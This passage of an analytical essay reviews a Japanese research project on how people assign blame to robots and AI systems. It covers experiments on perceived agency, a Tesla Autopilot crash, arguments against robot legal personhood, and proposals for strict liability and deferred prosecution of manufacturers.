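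The correlation between a robot's perceived agency and the blame it receives can change sign when everyone can see who caused the failure. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) showed 63 people videos of a humanoid robot failing at simple tasks. Some participants saw it fail through an apparent lack of ability, for example by dropping a toy giraffe on the way to a box. Others saw it fail through an apparent lack of effort, for example by picking up the giraffe properly and then throwing it away. On a scale from 1 to 5, the robot received average ratings of 2.12 for agency and 1.55 for blame when it seemed unable, and 2.80 for agency and 2.04 for blame when it seemed not to try. Across all participants, agency and blame ratings had a correlation of 0.82.

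The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because van der Woerdt and Haselager asked whether the robot controlled the situation and made its own decisions, which is closer to autonomy than Kawai's questions about memory and planning. Even their highest average for blame was low. But *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) also linked perceived mind to greater blame when the machine plainly did the damage, using scenarios based on real incidents, such as an AI system labelling African Americans in photographs as gorillas.

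Both patterns make sense, because people judge one another in the same way. If a swab goes missing during an operation, the staff will probably suspect the trainee before the senior surgeon. But if they know the senior surgeon left it in the patient, they will blame her more than they would have blamed the trainee, because she should have known better. Similarly, people may be less likely to suspect a robot that seems capable, but may blame it more once they know it was at fault.

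In the final report, Asada expects a machine's share of responsibility to rise as it becomes more autonomous, and he sees accidents in which people and machines act together as an urgent problem. But it is often unclear who caused what in such accidents, and if the game is a good guide, people will tend to blame themselves when they share control with a machine that seems clever.

The experiment by Kawai and colleagues may not be a good guide to whom people hold responsible in general, since the stakes were a few hundred yen and all the participants were young and Japanese. Kawai and colleagues acknowledge that people might blame a machine more for a death or a large financial loss. They also used a single question about responsibility, although the word can mean causing something, owing an apology, deserving punishment or having to pay. A participant who thought the robot should explain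 itself and one who thought it should be punished could have given the same rating. Kawai and colleagues add that the appropriate kind of responsibility may depend on whether a robot can feel pain or own property.

### The survey about filmed accidents

The project's other study did separate some of these meanings. Kawai's group worked with lawyers, two other research projects and staff from Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, to write and film three fictional accidents. One involved a conversation robot, one a self-driving car and one a power-assist suit, which adds motor power to the wearer's movements. After trials at the museum with 50 people at a time, the team ran an online survey.

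Respondents held the robot less responsible than its user or its maker. Those who blamed the user said she had trusted the AI too much, and those who blamed the maker said it should have foreseen and prevented the danger. Some thought it wrong to place too much responsibility on either. Respondents tended to think the maker should apologise and explain what had happened, and were less inclined to want the maker punished.

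In the final report, Asada calls the online survey large but does not give the number of respondents or their scores. The report shows the order of the results, but not how much less responsible people held the robot or whether the gap was the same for the car and the suit. The results as reported are therefore weak evidence for his suggestion that the public might find it hard to accept robots as legally responsible, which the project used in its case against robot personhood.

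Other Japanese research supports the general result. Tanibe and Karasawa, in *Responsibility judgments toward traffic accidents by autonomous cars*, found that respondents did not accept that the AI was "responsible" for a crash, even when it behaved as if it had a mind. In *The attribution of responsibility to the manufacturer and/or user after an accident* (2021), a later study of a pedestrian's death, they found that people who saw the AI as a cause also saw the manufacturer and the user as causes. So people don't necessarily treat blame as a fixed amount to divide up, and they may still hold humans responsible when they see the machine as a cause.

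People elsewhere, and in other situations, are more willing to hold a robot responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) compared reactions to a robot pilot and a human pilot in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants judged the act about equally wrong in both cases but held the robot less morally responsible than the human. The difference was largest in Germany and smallest in the United States. Participants still held the robot quite responsible, with an average score above the midpoint of the scale overall and in the American and German samples.

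The wording of a story also affects the answers. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) ran seven experiments with short written stories about what a robot or a human did. They built on a known asymmetry in how people judge side effects. In the philosopher Joshua Knobe's original example, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he does not care what it does to the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally if it suffers, but few say he helped it intentionally if it benefits.

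When the stories by O'Reilly and colleagues described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not think it had acted more intentionally. They rated the human higher on both responsibility and intention when the consequences were bad. After the researchers removed the mental descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, participants instead saw more intention in good consequences than in bad ones and gave more praise for them, whether the story was about a robot or a human. The researchers suggest that people choose a charitable explanation when a story contains no sign of a guilty mind.

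Asada's project gave its participants similar cues. In the game, the robot nodded and promised to do its best, while the computer neither moved nor spoke. Participants may have been responding partly to that promise. In the films, similarly, a scriptwriter who has a conversation robot "decide" or "want" something may change how much responsibility viewers assign to it.

### What people believe and who deserves the blame

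None of these studies can show that a robot deserves blame. This is clearest in the game, where the researchers had invented the average and fixed how often each partner would demand more. They were responsible for the disappointing result, but the questionnaire did not offer them as an answer. Sota's choices were random, so whatever feelings participants saw in it had nothing to do with their losses. Yet participants who thought Sota could feel tended to hold it more responsible.

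People can also be wrong to hold something fully responsible even when it has agency. Van der Woerdt and Haselager give the example of domestic animals. A dog that steals a sausage from the table has pursued and achieved a goal, but it does not know right from wrong the way a responsible person does.

*Robots to Blame?* (2020) takes a stricter view, arguing that blaming a robot does not meet the rational conditions for blame and is also morally wrong in itself. The first claim is plausible for present robots. If blame is meant to make someone recognise a wrong and answer for it, blaming Sota is pointless. Asada could accept this and reply that a future robot might be able to answer for its conduct. The second claim is harder to accept as a general rule, since a person who curses a jammed printer does not seem to wrong anyone. It is more convincing when blaming the machine lets a responsible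 human escape blame.

The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2023), in *ロボットは謝るべきか?* ("Should robots apologise?"), argues that robots cannot bear responsibility even though people attribute it to them, and warns that robots' apologies may obscure human responsibility. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted hate speech in 2016, Microsoft itself apologised. The designers of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, by contrast, programmed it to apologise whenever a user tells it to. An apology like Alexa's would give the respondents in the film survey neither the apology nor the explanation they wanted from the maker.

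What people believe about blame still affects whom they complain to and which products they accept. Asada advises makers to consider how a robot's apparent mental abilities will affect judgments of responsibility after an accident. The advice is sensible, but a dishonest maker could use it too. Suppose a shop installs a bargaining robot that seems very intelligent, and a customer pays far too much. If she reacts like the participants in the game, she may blame her own poor bargaining and never ask how the shop set the robot's prices.

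## Legal responsibility and the case against robot personhood

According to JST's outline, the researchers on Asada's project would work out a legal device for each of the three stages of machine autonomy they assumed, drawing on existing doctrines of legal personality and the history of the idea of a person. They would also develop legal provisions through mock trials with an android.

Neither part of this plan seems to have gone ahead. Asada's list of the project's events in the final report includes no mock trial. The closest event was a series of three workshops in 2018, where members of the public watched the filmed accidents and discussed who was responsible. Asada also does not assign a legal device to any stage of autonomy. One reason may be that the group studying the conditions for personhood broke up in August 2018, and Inatani's group took over its work. Earlier that month, the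 first group had held a seminar in Oxford on the legal personality of robots. According to the annual report for fiscal 2018, participants noted that courts in various places had begun to recognise nature as a legal person, and suggested extending the same reasoning to robots. Inatani's group was more interested in accidents, and in whether personhood would help the law deal with them.

### Why fault is hard to prove

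A crash on the Tomei expressway shows the difficulty. On 29 April 2018, two cars collided in the third lane and a car behind them stopped. One of a group of motorcyclists noticed the stopped car too late, hit it and fell. A Tesla running on its Autopilot assistance system then approached behind another car. The driver in front saw the obstruction and changed lanes, but the Tesla went straight on and sped up, killing one rider and injuring two others. The case went to a criminal trial, and Inatani's group discussed it with philosophers in 2020. A committee of the Society of Automotive Engineers of Japan also studied the crash, and in December 2022 it held a mock trial about a fictional accident involving a similar system.

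Although the driver is the obvious person to blame for not watching the road, people use such a system so that they can do less, and the better it works, the less often they have to correct it. Inatani's next project, which ran from 2020 to 2023, tested the effect of this. In its final report, *マルチ・スピーシーズ社会における法的責任分配原理* ("Principles for allocating legal responsibility in a multi-species society"), he writes that the more capable a machine is, the harder people find it to manage the risks it creates. His team attributes this to the low-prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, tend to miss it when it appears. He gives no figures in the report, but if the finding is right, telling drivers to pay more attention will not achieve much.

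Blaming the developer is no easier, as Inatani explained in a January 2024 written opinion on self-driving cars for Japan's Digital Agency. In Japanese criminal law, negligence means failing to prevent a harm that one could concretely foresee. The developer of a system that learns from statistics knows that it will cause some accidents, but she can't know which object it will misidentify, or when. A court could therefore convict or acquit her depending on how broadly it described what she should have foreseen.

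Civil law has a similar problem. Under Japan's current rules, whoever operates a car pays for the injuries it causes, and the maker pays nothing unless the operator or insurer can prove a defect or malfunction. Software by itself does not count as a product under the product liability law. Even a well-designed system will sometimes make a mistake, so a single crash does not show that the design was defective.

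Such cases already occur. Nezu (2021), in *AI技術を巡る刑法的問題の概説と解決の試み*, cites the transport ministry's figures for automatic brakes in 2017. Of 340 reported problems, 88 involved brakes that failed to work properly, and 72 of those ended in a crash.

Inatani fears that nobody will develop AI if makers can be punished for its mistakes, and that nobody will buy it if users can be. This is probably exaggerated, since people already make and drive cars even though cars kill people. But developers who can't tell in advance what would count as negligence have good reason to worry, because they can't be sure that being careful will protect them.

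### Three reasons against personhood

If a machine had legal personhood, it could itself be liable. Inatani's group studied unusual precedents for this, including Roman slaves, who were property but could do business for their owners. It also studied whether Japan's emperor holds the rights that the constitution guarantees. In the annual report for fiscal 2019, the researchers wrote that AI should not receive legal personhood. They qualified this in the final report of 2021, concluding that the drawbacks of creating legal personhood for AI outweighed the benefits at that stage.

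Their first worry was the effect on humans. The law now treats every human as a person from birth, whatever their abilities. If lawmakers gave machines personhood for having some essential feature of persons, such as reason or emotion, they might exclude humans who lack it. A newborn cannot plan, and someone with advanced dementia may not remember their promises, so both could fail a test that a good AI system would pass.

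This is a real danger if one test applies to everybody. But a legislature could keep birth as the rule for humans and add a separate route for machines, much as it has for companies, without taking rights from any human. The argument is therefore better as a warning about how to define personhood than as a reason never to extend it. It also counts against the project's own starting point, because granting personhood at a certain stage of autonomy is a test of this kind, as is granting it on the basis of pain and empathy, the capacities that Asada wants robots to develop.

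The researchers also argued that company law can already handle compensation and representation. If a firm's delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the firm can pay her from its own funds or its insurance. If the robot orders new tyres, the firm is the party to the contract. Making the robot a legal person seems to add nothing in either case.

This seems to me the best of their reasons, because they identify something that already does what personhood was supposed to do. But a company with money owes the pedestrian nothing unless the law makes it liable, so it is still difficult for her to prove fault. Electronic personhood would not remove that difficulty either, since she would have to prove that the robot was at fault.

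Their last reason was that people could misuse a new kind of legal person to escape responsibility. A taxi operator might register each driverless car as a person with a small bank account, and tell an injured passenger to sue the car. Companies already make something similar possible. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, the injured man alleged that a taxi owner had spread his cabs over ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. So the risk is not peculiar to robots, and lawmakers could reduce it by requiring more insurance. But they have little reason to create another such shield if company law already provides the benefits that robot personhood would bring.

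Asada adds that the public might not accept electronic personhood, citing the film survey. The survey is weak support for this because it was about who was responsible for an accident, not who should have legal status. Most people accept that a company can owe them money without believing that it has a mind.

### Whether punishing a machine makes sense

In criminal law, punishment is supposed to express blame, so compensation is not the only issue. Kawaguchi (2022) reviews the Japanese debate in *ロボット・AIに対する刑罰をめぐる最近の議論*. Shinya Fukamachi sees little point in asking whether AI can be punished, since the state could destroy a dangerous system or delete its program without deciding whether the system was responsible. Takeyoshi Imai is more willing to punish AI, provided it can learn well enough to meet a duty to prevent harm. The punishment would be to alter its algorithm so that it could safely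 return to use.

Nezu points out that it is unclear whom the state would be punishing. Self-driving cars exchange data over a network, so each car may be more like a limb than an individual. Reprogramming only the car that crashed would do little to prevent another accident, because other cars of the same model would still have the fault. Reprogramming all of them would make sense as a repair, but it would also punish cars that had not crashed.

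Another criminal lawyer, Takaaki Matsumiya, doubts that there would be anything to blame. If engineers program an AI to always put the law first, it will choose as a law-abiding person would, even when the result is bad. To deserve blame, it would need something like human desires and the ability to do wrong. Kawaguchi agrees, and thinks it would be wrong to create such a being on purpose, because it would suffer when its desires were frustrated. He cites Asada's 2018 article on robots that feel pain as an example of the proposal he rejects. Asada wants pain to lead to empathy, not temptation, but he would still have to answer the objection about suffering.

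Nezu proposes a more modest use of machine responsibility. He imagines a customer test-driving a car when the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. She has no time to react, the automatic brake fails for reasons nobody can discover, and the crash injures a couple in the other car. Nezu would treat the AI as responsible, without punishing it, purely as a legal fiction to keep prosecutors from stretching the law to charge the customer or the maker.

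Kawaguchi objects that makers could hide real failings behind the fiction, since it is often impossible to tell why an AI system did what it did. He would rather say openly that nobody is to blame and that society has accepted the risk. That seems better, because it protects people who did nothing wrong just as well, without suggesting that someone else is to blame.

### Making companies answer for accidents

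In the project's final report, the researchers propose placing the burden on companies instead of granting robots personhood. They argue for wider strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof of fault, and for regulation based on how likely and how serious the harm is. They also want companies to have a duty to answer for accidents, and propose a scheme adapted from the American practice of deferring prosecution. They acknowledge that these proposals are far from existing law.

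In April 2021, JST's evaluators judged the project's results sufficient but complained that the final report did not explain the alternative concretely. They thought readers could not fully grasp the results from it alone. The complaint is fair. Inatani does not set out the scheme in the final report of his next project either, but he does in his 2024 opinion for the Digital Agency, which gives his own views. The opinion deals mainly with self-driving cars, though he wants similar rules on liability and penalties for AI systems in general.

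He would make the manufacturer pay for the damage its driving system causes, whether or not anyone can show a defect. An operator would also be liable if the way it used the system substantially affected how the car behaved. The aim is to give makers a reason to keep improving safety. Suppose a software change would cost 100 million yen and prevent crashes that would otherwise cost victims 150 million. A maker that has to pay for every crash will make the change. If it has to pay only when victims prove a defect, and they can do so in only a third of crashes, it expects to pay 50 million and will save money by not making the change.

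Inatani would exempt makers from paying for harm from risks that they could not have discovered through a proper search. Otherwise they might spend too much looking for unknown dangers and delay a useful technology. The maker would still compensate the victim straight away, and the state would reimburse the maker if the maker later proved to a committee of experts that the exemption applied. This brings back a question much like that of fault, because the committee has to decide what a proper search would have involved.

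In criminal law, he notes that Japan's offence of causing death or injury through professional negligence applies only to individuals. He thinks the trouble more often lies in how a company is run, yet prosecutors might charge a quality manager after a crash. He would normally protect individuals from prosecution if the car had met official performance standards. Companies would face heavy penalties for supplying cars that fell short, lying to obtain certification or obstructing an investigation.

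In a deferred prosecution agreement, a company suspected of a crime admits the facts, pays compensation and penalties, helps investigators and reforms itself, and in return the prosecutor postpones the case. American prosecutors have used these agreements widely since the mid-2000s. Companies there have strong reasons to sign, because they are liable for crimes their employees commit in the course of business, and a conviction can bring enormous fines and the loss of licences. In some cases, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty.

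Under Inatani's version, a car maker would promise to share what it knew about the accident, identify any employee who had acted in bad faith, fix the driving system and change how it managed safety. If it broke its promises, the authorities would prosecute it and could withdraw its certification. After a crash like the one on the Tomei expressway, the regulator could tell other makers what it had learned. A trial of one driver or engineer is much less likely to produce that information.

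Kawaguchi thinks the idea would suit Japan in one respect, because Japanese prosecutors already have discretion over whether to bring charges. But he wants safeguards against arbitrary decisions and sees major obstacles, since Japan would have to extend criminal liability for companies and rethink what punishment is for. Inatani wants these agreements because regulators know less than companies do, but for the same reason regulators may struggle to tell whether a company has disclosed everything. Rewards for whistleblowers would help, and the scheme would be much weaker without them.

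### Decisions made by people and machines together

The theory behind these proposals is Inatani's, not Asada's. Inatani argues that modern law sorts everything into subjects, who act and answer for their actions, and objects, which subjects control. If a machine influences its user, the law can either treat her as a subject and require her to resist the influence, or treat her as an object and require the designer to predict how the machine will affect her. He thinks both requirements are often impossible to meet, because the user does not notice the influence and the designer cannot foresee it.

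In *人・法・ロボット* ("People, law, robots"), a 2023 article, he compares people and robots to people and dogs, who shape each other's behaviour by living together. He thinks lawmakers should not decide in advance what people ought to be like and then force technology to fit. Instead, those who develop and use a machine should assess how it affects people, set goals, monitor the results and make changes if necessary, with the people affected taking part. He calls this agile governance and contrasts it with the European Commission's proposed AI rules, which required human oversight of high-risk systems. Partly because he doubts free will, he does not want the law to depend on an ideal of rational, self-controlled individuals.

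The dichotomy is too sharp, since courts can already divide responsibility between several people and take account of the pressures someone was under. Inatani's scheme also still has subjects, namely the companies that pay and sign agreements. Most of his practical proposals do not depend on the theory. Strict liability gives makers a reason to improve their cars whatever we think about subjects and objects, and the low-prevalence effect alone explains why ordering drivers to concentrate may fail.

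The theory matters more for a suggestion raised in the legal group of Asada's project that it might be better to recognise moral or legal agency in AI without making it a person. Agency here seems to mean that a machine actively influences what people do and is more than a tool they use. If a car's calm voice and smooth steering lead drivers to look away from the road, a court could consider this when deciding how much to blame a driver. It could also ask the maker to change the design. Neither step would require giving the car any rights or duties.

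This idea is useful, but calling it "agency" is confusing, because a casino's lighting also influences people and nobody thinks the lighting can act wrongly. Asada requires much more than influence from a moral agent, and he expects a machine's share of responsibility to grow with its autonomy. Under Inatani's scheme for self-driving cars, companies pay, so the machine has no share of responsibility, however autonomous it is.

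In April 2021, the evaluators gave their own reasons for calling personhood premature: nobody had yet built AI or robots with "autonomy", and the public tended not to accept machines as responsible for accidents. The first reason could stop applying as machines improve. The project's argument from company law does not depend on how capable machines become, as long as there is a company behind them that can pay.
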